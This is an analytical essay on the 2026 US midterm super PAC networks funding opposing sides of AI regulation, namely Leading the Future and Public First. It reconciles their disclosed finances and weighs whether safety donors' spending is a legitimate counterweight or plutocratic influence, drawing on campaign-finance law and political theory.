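# Wealthy Donors on Both Sides of AI Regulation: Counterweight or Plutocratic Influence?

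## Who paid for AI campaigns in the 2026 midterms, and under what rules

In the November 2026 US midterms, two rival networks of political committees spent heavily to influence how Congress will regulate artificial intelligence. Leading the Future supported candidates who want light rules set only by the federal government. Nearly all of its disclosed money came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First supported candidates who want binding safeguards on AI. Its backers include the AI company Anthropic, several Anthropic employees, and other donors whose names are not public.

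Some people see the spending in support of AI safeguards as a necessary counterweight to an industry that would otherwise face no organised opposition. Others object to both networks as plutocratic, meaning that they let wealth govern. The industry's defenders answer that companies are entitled to speak up about laws that affect them, and that the real special interest is a small circle of donors worried about AI risk.

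"Safety donors" are the people and companies that fund campaigns for binding safeguards, and "industry donors" are those that fund campaigns for light federal rules or a single federal standard. The second label is contested because Anthropic is as much part of the industry as OpenAI. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that argues for tighter limits on political money, treats both companies and their executives and investors as one group. It reports that this group has given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits.

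### The legal vehicles

Federal law treats giving money to a candidate differently from spending money on messages about a candidate. Contributions to a candidate's campaign, known as hard money, are capped and public. In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, and corporations could not contribute from their treasuries.

Two court decisions in 2010 made super PACs possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent election spending by corporations and unions, reasoning that an advertisement made without the candidate's involvement does not carry the risk of corruption that a direct gift does. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington applied this reasoning to donors. It held that because independent spending does not corrupt, gifts to a group that only spends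 independently do not corrupt either, so Congress may not cap them. Super PACs may therefore take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on elections. They may not give directly to candidates (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*) or coordinate their advertising with them.

Super PACs spend most of their money on independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that expressly urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate. Committees must report large ones within a day or two as an election approaches, so the public record of advertising is nearly current. They disclose their donors later. According to Akin's *Compliance Reminder* (2026), committees on the quarterly schedule owed a post-election report on 3 December covering activity up to 23 November, and the report for the rest of the year is due on 31 January 2027.

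The other vehicle is the 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. These groups exist to advocate on issues, but they may also do some election work and give to super PACs, and they need not publish their donors. A super PAC must name the nonprofit as its donor, but the people who gave to the nonprofit can stay anonymous, so critics call this dark money. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, criticised Public First for this arrangement. Dark money also funds campaigns unrelated to AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, estimates that at least $1.9 billion of it went into the 2024 federal races.

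### The two networks

Leading the Future came first, in August 2025. It copied the design of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it. The lead committee collects the money and passes it to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October 2026 for candidates friendly to data centres. The network also has an allied 501(c)(4), Build American AI. It also copied Fairshake's approach to advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) described a plan to run ads on subjects that move voters, such as immigration and the economy, even if the ads never mention AI.

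The donor list is short. *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's Citation Needed tracker, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway, and $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity. OpenAI maintains that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Separately from the couple's combined $25 million, Greg Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, in the second half of 2025, as Singh reported in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*.

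The network mainly wants preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, speaks of a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", so the group does not present itself as opposed to all regulation. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quotes its opposition to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". How much preemption would loosen the rules depends on what Congress put in place of the state laws. States have been writing AI laws because Congress has not, and if a federal law cancelled theirs and added little of its own, developers would have fewer binding duties than they have now.

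Public First formed in response to Leading the Future. Its lead super PAC registered on 12 December 2025, according to Citation Needed. Two former members of Congress lead the network: Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its structure differs from Leading the Future's mainly in having a 501(c)(4) parent, Public First Action, which collects money and passes part of it to the super PACs. The network wants stricter oversight of AI developers. Anthropic supports the stronger laws that states such as New York and California have passed.

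Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, on terms that bar the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Individuals gave directly to the super PACs. The largest such gift was $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists five more Anthropic employees, including Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000) and Jan Leike ($400,000). The tracker groups these gifts under "Anthropic PBC", for a total of $3.15 million, but the money came from staff and is separate from the company's $20 million. Donors from outside Anthropic include Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley ($500,000) and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind ($250,000).

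Public First Action claimed to have raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). If so, Anthropic's known gift was about a quarter of the total, and most of the rest came from people the public cannot identify. Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic therefore looks too strong on the disclosed figures, though some of the unidentified donors may also work at the company or own shares in it.

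A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, entered the campaign in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and labour unions, set up to counter the money behind Leading the Future. The $5 million was announced at the launch and is not an audited total, and the description does not specify how much came from union treasuries and how much from individual employees. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that in October the group began a campaign against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts. Its donors matter to the argument over legitimacy because union money comes from many members rather than from one billionaire.

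### Counting each dollar once

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because some measure what donors promised and others measure what committees received, transferred to one another, or spent on advertising.

Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. NOTUS explained that this total included affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. Some press reports attributed the total to official filings, but Leading the Future's 2025 filing lists $50.3 million in receipts for the lead committee. By April the announced total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), after a quarter in which the lead committee raised another $25 million. Receipts in public filings had then reached only about $76 million. The difference may consist of unpaid pledges and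 money held by Build American AI, which does not report its donors. At least one pledge was not fulfilled, because the Brockmans withdrew from a second gift of $25 million. The Los Angeles Times linked $100 million to Andreessen Horowitz in June, but the filings show half that sum from the firm's founders.

Transfers between the network's committees make it easy to count the same money twice. The lead committee buys no advertising itself, but sends money to Think Big and American Mission. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* records payments of $5 million to each in December 2025 and again in February 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported a further $10 million to each in the second quarter. Adding together the receipts of all three committees would count the $40 million transferred twice. Citation Needed's *Networks* seems to have made a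 similar error. It gave the network's combined receipts as $75.8 million in July and $80.8 million in its November version. Gifts from outside donors still add up to the lower figure, and the extra $5 million equals one internal transfer.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, avoids counting the same money twice in its statistics. Its *Campaign finance data* excludes transfers to affiliated committees and contributions to other political committees from "money spent."

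Bloomberg counted at least $54 million in spending by Leading the Future, in a post-election report that NDTV Profit carried, while Citation Needed's tracker listed $37.3 million in independent expenditures as of 22 November. Both figures can be right. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. It had received about $76 million, which implies that it spent roughly $55 million, close to Bloomberg's figure. This suggests that Bloomberg counted all spending and Citation Needed counted only advertising in federal races. The difference of about $17 million would then cover salaries, consultants and state contests, including more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. This is an inference from the totals, and no itemised account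 confirms it.

Public First's finances are harder to reconcile. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by 30 September, but according to Transformer's tracker, $15.4 million of that came from the network's parent nonprofit and $4.05 million from its lead super PAC. A donation to the lead super PAC could therefore be counted in two committees' receipts. Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported $18.49 million in independent expenditures by 1 December, and Defending Our Values had reported $7.4 million by 22 October. That is about $26 million in total, but the network says it spent over $63 million on the midterms. Late advertising for Republicans may account for some of the difference. The rest would have to be spending that independent-expenditure reports don't cover, such as issue advertising, state races, research and staff. Public First Action is itself registered with the FEC for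 "electioneering communications", which are broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election without asking for a vote. The $63 million may well be accurate, but it deserves less confidence than the $26 million because it comes from an interested party.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by the network's own account | Over $140 million by April, with affiliates (Axios) | Over $80 million by 30 June (Axios) |
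| Raised from outside donors, in federal filings | About $76 million (Citation Needed) | No comparable total; the parent nonprofit does not publish its donors |
| Spent, all purposes | At least $54 million (NDTV Profit) | Over $63 million, the group's own figure (NDTV Profit) |
| Of which independent expenditures in federal races | $37.3 million by 22 November (Citation Needed) | About $26 million, partly to 22 October (Citation Needed, Transformer) |
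| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled at the time of the count (NDTV Profit) | 10 of 17 (NDTV Profit) |

The win counts are poor evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway, and many of them had little record on AI. Public First chose fewer candidates and put more than half of its reported advertising into one contest, the unsuccessful campaign of the New York legislator Alex Bores. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, while Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A primary in a one-party district often decides who goes to Congress, so a network can help to choose a member without persuading the wider electorate.

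### How large the sums were

Bloomberg's figures for the two networks add up to at least $117 million. According to Bloomberg, Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, nearly four times as much, and Fairshake spent $166 million. Andreessen Horowitz is one of Fairshake's main donors, so the same firm helps fund two of the largest single-issue networks of the cycle.

MAGA Inc. was larger still. Its post-election *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on 3 December, shows that it started the year with $304.4 million, received $170.3 million, paid out $471.2 million and had $3.5 million left. Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026) quoted the New York Times, which set that spending beside "landslide Republican losses". The $471.2 million is a gross figure that may include payments to other committees. It should not be added to Musk's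 total, because a dollar that a donor gives to a committee can be counted again when the committee spends it.

AI money was a modest part of the total, but it can be a much larger share in a single House primary, where a few hundred thousand dollars can exceed everything the candidates raise. Al Olszewski, who ran in a Republican congressional primary in Montana, lost by 30 points to an opponent backed by $877,000 in ads from a super PAC on the Leading the Future side. "There was no way as a grassroots person that I could compete," he told the Los Angeles Times. The margin was so wide that he might have lost without the ads, but his complaint is about having to compete against that much money.

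### Lawful spending and legitimate spending

Under the rules that followed from *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, a person may give $25 million to a super PAC, and a company may give $20 million to a nonprofit. Some details are disputed. For instance, a watchdog has alleged that Leading the Future broke disclosure rules by routing over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. That allegation concerns how the network reported its payments, and would not affect the right to spend such sums even if regulators upheld it.

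Whether the spending is legal is a separate question from whether it is democratically legitimate. Legitimacy depends on whether citizens, including those on the losing side, have good reason to accept the result as the product of a fair process. A process is fair in this sense to the extent that citizens have roughly equal opportunities to influence it whatever their wealth, voters can find out who is trying to persuade them, and elected officials answer to voters rather than to funders. Very large donations most directly strain the first condition, political equality. Someone can think the Supreme Court read the Constitution correctly and still think the resulting elections fall short on all three.

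The fairness of a procedure is separate from the quality of its outcomes, since even a law bought by a single billionaire might be wise. Some political philosophers hold that a system earns part of its legitimacy from the quality of its decisions, and on that view the merits of AI safeguards would count in favour of the donors who promoted them. But industry donors can make the same argument, because they also believe their policies would serve the country, by keeping it ahead of China or speeding up medical research. Judging between the two camps by outcomes therefore requires first settling the policy dispute that the election was partly about. A safety donor who says the danger from AI is grave enough to excuse unequal influence may be right, but that is a reason to override a fair procedure, not evidence that the procedure was fair.

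Legitimacy in this procedural sense comes in degrees, so political spending by AI safety donors could be more legitimate than spending by the industry and still not be very legitimate.

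## The case that safety money is a needed counterweight

Before safety donors entered the contest, a few investors and executives had announced more than $100 million to elect a Congress friendly to the AI industry, and no group on the other side had comparable money. Defenders of the safety donors argue that a second set of wealthy donors therefore makes the process fairer, even if a fair system would give neither set so much influence.

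### What donors and organisers say

Anthropic (2026) gave this reason in February, when it announced its first $20 million for Public First Action. It wrote that "vast resources" had flowed to organisations opposed to safeguards, that few organised efforts supported safeguards, and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". It also denied acting out of self-interest, arguing that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself.

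In July Anthropic gave another $20 million, for a total of $40 million, and described the gift as a way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate" (Anthropic, 2026). Neither gift can be spent on federal, state or local elections, so Anthropic's money does not directly fund a response to the industry's campaign advertising. It may help indirectly. A 501(c)(4) must keep election work from becoming its main activity, so a large fund reserved for public education gives the nonprofit room to spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

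Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, is a clearer example of a donor paying for a counterweight. He told Transformer that he gave because he was worried about the industry's political spending and wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can". He said Leading the Future in particular had motivated him.

In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, Brad Carson of Public First said he wanted candidates to be able to discuss AI policy without worrying that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep". Axios reported that when the group announced its June fundraising total, he promised that "no elected official will stand alone" in backing AI safeguards. Carson was offering legislators something like insurance, with money to defend them if the industry attacks them for supporting safeguards.

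### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind these statements can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Industry money already puts pressure on legislators who favour AI rules.
2. The people who would benefit from safeguards are numerous but unorganised, so they will not raise comparable sums themselves.
3. The law that permits unlimited spending will not change soon.
4. If safety donors abstain, only one side will have large sums to spend.
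5. Legislators are freer to follow their voters when there is money on both sides than when there is money on one.

Therefore, safety donors' spending makes the process more legitimate than it would be without them.

There is good evidence that the industry set out to pressure lawmakers. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target after he sponsored New York's AI safety law. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, telling WIRED that the network meant to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out". Meta also announced $65 million for two super PACs of its own that focus on state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times. Still, companies failed twice in 2025 to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI, as NOTUS noted.

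The premise that the beneficiaries are unorganised draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue interests all their members share. Suppose AI safeguards would be worth $50 to each of 200 million people, or $10 billion in total. Each would benefit whether or not they helped pay for a campaign for them, and one person's $50 would not noticeably change the campaign's chances. Most people would therefore contribute nothing, even if they wanted it to succeed. An investor with billions of dollars in AI companies has more reason to give, because a favourable law could repay a $25 million gift many times over.

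Olson also identified an exception that helps the safety donors' case. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member values the shared benefit enough to pay for it alone. A rich person who is very worried about AI can play this role for everyone else who wants safeguards. But that person also chooses which safeguards to fund, and may not share the public's priorities. The public may want protection from job losses or high electricity bills, while the donor may care most about AI-enabled biological weapons.

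The law will probably continue to allow unlimited donations to super PACs in the near future. Overturning *Citizens United* would require either the Supreme Court to reverse itself or a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The Campaign Legal Center wants the decision overturned, but it also proposes stronger disclosure and better enforcement of the rule that super PACs must be independent of candidates. Congress could adopt those measures through ordinary legislation, but donations would still be unlimited. Donors who say they spend only because the law allows their opponents to spend would be more convincing if they also supported changing the law.

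The weakest premise is that without large safety donors only one side would have money, since many smaller donations could also fund the safety side. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested in 2025 that a thousand people could each give a candidate the legal maximum of about $7,000 across a primary and a general election. Together they would raise $7 million of hard money, which candidates can spend as they like. He also thought that hard money bought more influence per dollar than super PAC money. People who can spare $7,000 are not a cross-section of the public, but a thousand of them giving capped and disclosed sums would strain political equality less than one person giving $7 million.

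Candidates can also refuse industry support. Bleeding the Future, a campaign run by the organisers of a ChatGPT boycott, brought together more than 50 grassroots organisations to ask politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future. The pledge can make the network's endorsement embarrassing, but it cannot stop a super PAC from running advertisements against a legislator who signs it. The counterweight argument is therefore strongest where a legislator faces a serious threat and smaller donors cannot raise enough money in time to counter it.

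### How a threat can change a vote

The main reason safety donors give for organising is the 2024 campaign of Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake raised $260 million, according to Astral Codex Ten. It spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. The advertisements attacked her character and did not mention crypto. She lost the primary. In Ohio, Fairshake spent about $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) summarises a New Yorker article in which a former employee of the crypto company Coinbase said that Fairshake was about "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection" and had little interest in explaining crypto.

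Attacks like these also influence people who were not the target. A legislator who watched Porter lose might support a crypto bill to avoid the same treatment, even if Fairshake spent nothing in that legislator's race. Measuring influence by payments would miss this effect.

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, built a formal model of this effect to explain why interest groups often get so much policy for so little money. The US sugar industry, for instance, gained over $1 billion from government support in 1998, while its political committees gave only $2.8 million over a two-year election cycle. In the model, a group can give one candidate $2,000 and threaten to give her opponent $10,000 if she withholds her support. She then has as much reason to cooperate as if the group had offered her $12,000. An earlier draft, *Political Threats and Patterns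 of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2004), found that in sufficiently close races both candidates may support the group without receiving any money, because each fears that refusing would send the money to the other.

The model also suggests how opposing money might help. The deciding voter chooses candidate A over candidate B when

b + ε + W(τ_A) − W(τ_B) + m_A − m_B > 0.

Here b is the electorate's average leaning towards A, and ε is a random shift in opinion. τ is how far each candidate supports the interest group's policy, and W is how voters feel about that policy, which the model assumes they dislike. m_A and m_B are the sums spent for each candidate. Only the difference between these sums affects the result, so a promise to spend $2 million for A would cancel a threat to spend $2 million for B. Chamon and Kaplan did not study two rival groups, so this extends their model.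 They tested the original model's predictions on House elections from 1984 to 1990, when legal limits kept each group's contributions small. They concluded that stricter limits always weaken interest groups' influence, which implies that super PACs, which have no spending limit, can make much larger threats.

In an example with invented numbers, a legislator has an 80% chance of re-election if she votes against an AI safety bill and an 82% chance if she votes for it, because her voters like the bill. An industry super PAC then threatens to attack anyone who supports it. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack will come, and that it would lower her chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The threat therefore lowers her chance by 5 points on average, to 77%, if she votes for the bill. She votes against it, and the super PAC doesn't have to spend money attacking her. If safety donors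 promise to defend her, and she expects their help to reduce the damage from 10 points to 2, the average loss falls to 1 point. Her chance after voting for the bill is then 81%, so she votes for it.

| | Chance of re-election if she votes against the bill | Chance if she votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| No outside money | 80% | 82% |
| Industry threat | 80% | 77% |
| Industry threat and a promise of help | 80% | 81% |
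| The same, and safety donors threaten to attack her if she votes against | 75% | 81% |

Safety donors' promise of help works only if the legislator believes it. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the help won't come, her chance of winning after voting for the bill is 79%, and she votes against it. Safety donors therefore have a reason to spend visibly in early contests, even expensive ones, because other legislators will judge the promise by what happened to the first people who relied on it.

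The example also shows a difference between using money to defend a legislator and using it to threaten her, which the word "counterweight" can blur. If the bill were unpopular and supporting it would lose her 2 points, the promise of help would not change her vote, because she would have an 80% chance if she opposed the bill and 77% if she supported it. With only this defensive money, she would still vote as her voters wanted. But threats from safety donors can override voters just as industry money can. If the donors also threatened to attack her for opposing the bill, her chance after a vote against it would fall to 75%, and she would support a bill that her voters did not want.

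Safety groups did both in 2026. Public First's spending for Bores answered an attack that Leading the Future had started. Guardrails Alliance, by contrast, spent more than $1 million each against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, citing TechCrunch. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Public First also put more than $1.6 million behind Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Her challenger, Nida Allam, was a progressive and not the industry's candidate. Public First may have had good reasons to support Foushee, who helps lead House Democrats' work on AI, but it does not seem to have been protecting her from industry money.

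### How much money a counterweight needs

The counterweight argument justifies only enough spending to cancel the threat from opposing donors. The blogger danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, made the fullest case for the Public First network when it launched. He argued that politicians face a difficult choice when large donors oppose what voters want, but have more reason to side with voters when there are large donors on both sides. He also thought that Public First could match its rival's influence with less money, because the first advertisements in a primary, which tell voters who a candidate is, have more effect than later ones.

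He then suggested that Public First should match Leading the Future's spending anyway, because it would get more for each dollar and could "blow LTF out of the water in terms of effectiveness". He believed that public support gave it a "social mandate" to do so. That may be a good plan for winning, but it goes beyond restoring balance. Whether popular support justifies that advantage is a separate question from whether the industry's threats needed an answer. In the Bores primary, Public First spent $15 million and Leading the Future spent $8 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. If danieleth is right that the first dollars matter most, that was considerably more than a counterweight required.

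The strength of the original threat is also uncertain. *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025) found that the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC or its employees also spent money in 61 of the 65 congressional races where Fairshake did in 2024. People familiar with Fairshake's decisions told Mueller that it had joined races it expected to win in order to build a fearsome reputation. Fairshake denied this, and AIPAC endorsed so many candidates that some overlap was inevitable. AIPAC also stayed out of the Ohio Senate race, so its spending cannot explain Brown's defeat. But Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years, and Brown might have lost even without Fairshake's $40 million.

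Astral Codex Ten called Porter a critic of crypto, but Mueller reported that she had taken no real position on the industry when Fairshake attacked her. If Mueller is right, the attack was mainly a warning, not punishment for a particular vote. Fairshake had also been vague about what it wanted. When Roberts (2024) asked what might cause it to stop supporting a candidate, its spokesman said only that it backed people who wanted to keep innovation and jobs in America. By 2025, an allied advocacy group was grading members of Congress on two crypto bills, which made it much clearer how to avoid being attacked.

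Legislators act on what they believe, so a threat can work even if it rests mostly on reputation. But a few visible defeats may then weaken it as much as rival donations would. Brown beat a Republican incumbent in Ohio in November 2026, and Miller and colleagues reported that the crypto industry's super PAC "spent big and lost even bigger". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members would now be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending. Safety donors can reply that nobody could have known this in 2025, when they had to decide. That is a fair defence of their first donations, but the case for repeating them in 2028 is weaker now that these results are known.

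### Galbraith's countervailing power

The idea that one concentration of power can check another has a long history in economics, and its best-known version is in John Kenneth Galbraith's *American Capitalism* (1952). Economists had traditionally relied on competition to restrain large companies, but by the mid-twentieth century a few firms dominated many American industries. Galbraith argued that another restraint had developed, because the people who dealt with these firms had organised themselves. Steelworkers formed a union strong enough to bargain with the steel companies. Retail chains such as Sears and A&P bought so much that manufacturers had to offer them lower prices. Weaker groups often could not organise without help, so Galbraith thought governments should assist them, as Congress had done when it protected union organising in 1935.

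Galbraith's theory fits the safety donors only in part. He located countervailing power on the opposite side of the market from the dominant firms, among their workers, customers and suppliers, and contrasted it with competition, which comes from other sellers. Anthropic is another seller that competes with OpenAI for funding, staff and customers, and WYSU (2026) reported that both companies were planning to sell shares to the public in 2026. A gift from Anthropic to fight a network funded by OpenAI's president looks more like competition between firms than like steelworkers bargaining with a steel company. This problem applies less to donors such as Cohen, but they are still wealthy individuals who represent only themselves. Unlike union members, who can vote out their leaders, people who want AI safeguards cannot remove a donor who spends badly on their behalf.

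More recent writers have emphasised the membership of such organisations. In *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021), the law professors Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs accept that the courts have blocked most limits on political spending. They conclude that the law should make it easier for poor and working-class people to build large organisations of their own. Their proposals for workers, tenants and debtors borrow from labour law, and include protecting organisers from retaliation, guaranteeing them places to meet, and making dues easy to collect. Like safety donors, they think campaign law is unlikely to change, but they would respond by organising people who lack money rather than by recruiting more wealthy donors.

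In *The Dispersion of Power* (2024), the political theorist Samuel Bagg argues that the main purpose of democracy is to prevent any group from capturing the state for private ends. This requires spreading power widely, especially by building organisations among people who currently have little. By this standard, safety donors deserve some credit, since two rival groups of donors are harder to satisfy at once than one. But Bagg's argument also suggests that their money would do more good if it built organisations that could later act without them. The union money in Guardrails Alliance therefore has a better claim to be countervailing power than a gift from an AI executive, though it is a small part of the total.

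Defenders of safety donors can reply that quarrels within an elite have often helped people outside it. In 1847 the British Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in textile factories to ten hours. Many landowning Tories voted for the limit, and some resented the factory owners, who had just won the repeal of tariffs on imported grain. Their motives made little difference to the workers who got shorter hours. Similarly, an AI company that supports regulation can contradict its competitors when they claim a rule is unworkable, and it has technical knowledge that a union or consumer group would struggle to acquire.

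But rival elites only check each other where they disagree. The British landowners were useful in 1847 partly because factory workers had already spent years campaigning for a specific demand, a ten-hour day. The two AI donor networks have much in common, and Bloomberg described both as "unabashed promoters of AI largely backed by tech money". When Public First launched, danieleth predicted that it would not oppose Leading the Future over data centres or energy production. People who object to a data centre near their home therefore gain little from having two AI networks instead of one. They have had more success organising locally, and 43 cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centre development, according to NDTV Profit.

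### Bloomberg and the gun lobby

Michael Bloomberg's campaign against the National Rifle Association (NRA) is perhaps the closest American precedent. The NRA had a reputation for ending the careers of politicians who supported gun control, and Bloomberg, a billionaire and then mayor of New York, decided to spend enough to change how politicians weighed that risk. His early results were mixed. In a Democratic primary for an Illinois House seat in February 2013, his super PAC spent over $2 million against a candidate who had once received high marks from the NRA, and she lost. That spring, a group he led spent about $12 million on advertisements urging senators to support wider background checks on gun buyers, but the proposal got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. In September, Colorado voters removed two state senators who had supported gun control, although Bloomberg had given about $350,000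 to defend them, nearly as much as the $360,000 or so the NRA had spent against them.

In 2014 Bloomberg pledged $50 million to a new organisation, Everytown for Gun Safety, and told the New York Times that his side needed to make politicians afraid of it, as the NRA did. He was openly offering to threaten politicians who opposed gun control as well as protect those who defied the NRA. Everytown joined with Moms Demand Action, a volunteer group founded after the Sandy Hook school shooting, so his money also supported volunteers who could lobby and campaign in their own communities. In Virginia's 2019 legislative elections, Everytown spent about $2.5 million and the NRA about $300,000. Democrats won both chambers and expanded background checks the next year. In 2022 Congress passed its first major gun law in almost three decades, with votes from 15 Republican senators, though the law did not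 include universal background checks.

Bloomberg's money probably contributed to these changes, but it is hard to say how much, because the 2022 law followed mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, and lawsuits and financial scandal had already weakened the NRA. The comparison suggests that countervailing money takes years to work and works best alongside an organised membership. Safety donors have one advantage over Bloomberg in that their opponent, Leading the Future, gets its money from a handful of donors. Bloomberg was using a private fortune against an organisation with a popular base, since the NRA claimed about five million members, many of whom voted on the issue.

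## The case that both sides' money is plutocratic

Someone who agreed with Bloomberg about guns could still object that no citizen should have $50 million worth of influence over a law that binds everyone. Some critics make the same objection to both AI networks. If wealth should not give a citizen more say in politics, it does not matter whether a donor wants stricter or looser AI rules.

### The argument from political equality

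The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version of this argument. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he distinguished having a liberty from being able to use it. A schoolteacher and a billionaire have the same right to buy a political advertisement, but the right is worth far more to the billionaire. Rawls accepted such differences for most liberties, but he thought political liberties must keep their "fair value", meaning that citizens with similar abilities and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their income. Michael Cohen gave $500,000 because he was worried about the industry's spending. A teacher who was just as worried could not have given that much, and Rawls thought a fair system would not let this difference in wealth determine how much political influence each of them has.

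American law rejects this reasoning. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed limits on contributions to prevent corruption, but struck down limits on spending. It called the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Rawls thought the decision was a serious mistake.

Joshua Cohen argued in *Money, Politics, Political Equality* (2001) that citizens have an interest in speaking and in having a fair chance to persuade one another, as well as in listening. He was replying to the argument, often made by defenders of unlimited spending, that more advertising leaves voters better informed. A voter in Alex Bores's district could have watched advertisements from both networks without any comparable way to address her neighbours.

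Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in *The Curse of American Politics* (1996), but he saw nothing wrong with an admired or persuasive person having more influence than others. He objected to influence that comes from an unjust distribution of wealth. On his view, a critic of the AI donors has to address whether their fortunes are fair, and cannot simply point out that they have more influence than other people.

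Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) best explains why a donor's good intentions would not justify greater political influence. People tend to understand their own interests better than other people's, and their judgements about the common good often favour their own interests without their noticing. An equal say protects everyone from these mistakes. A safety donor and Andreessen may each sincerely believe they are acting for all humanity, but that gives other citizens no reason to accept a smaller say.

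The political theorist Ryan Pevnick questioned the egalitarian case in *Does the Egalitarian Rationale for Campaign Finance Reform Succeed?* (2016). One difficulty is that money is only one source of unequal influence. Newspaper owners, celebrities and people with a lot of free time also have more than their share, and limiting only spending might increase their advantage. Egalitarians usually answer that they want equal opportunities for influence, so talent and effort may count but wealth may not. They then have to explain why wealth is worse than fame, which also depends partly on luck.

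Money differs from fame partly because it is easier to move. A celebrity's opinions on AI may carry little weight in rural Montana, but $877,000 buys the same advertising there whoever spends it. The objection that other kinds of influence are also unequal seems to weaken the case for strict equality more than the case against a $25 million gift.

### Corruption, persuasion and who can run

Complaints about political money often combine three different wrongs: corrupting officials, having unequal influence over voters, and controlling who can run for office. Christiano's *Money in Politics* (2012) draws similar distinctions and describes wealthy donors as possible "gatekeepers" who decide which candidates are viable. These charges do not apply equally to the two AI networks.

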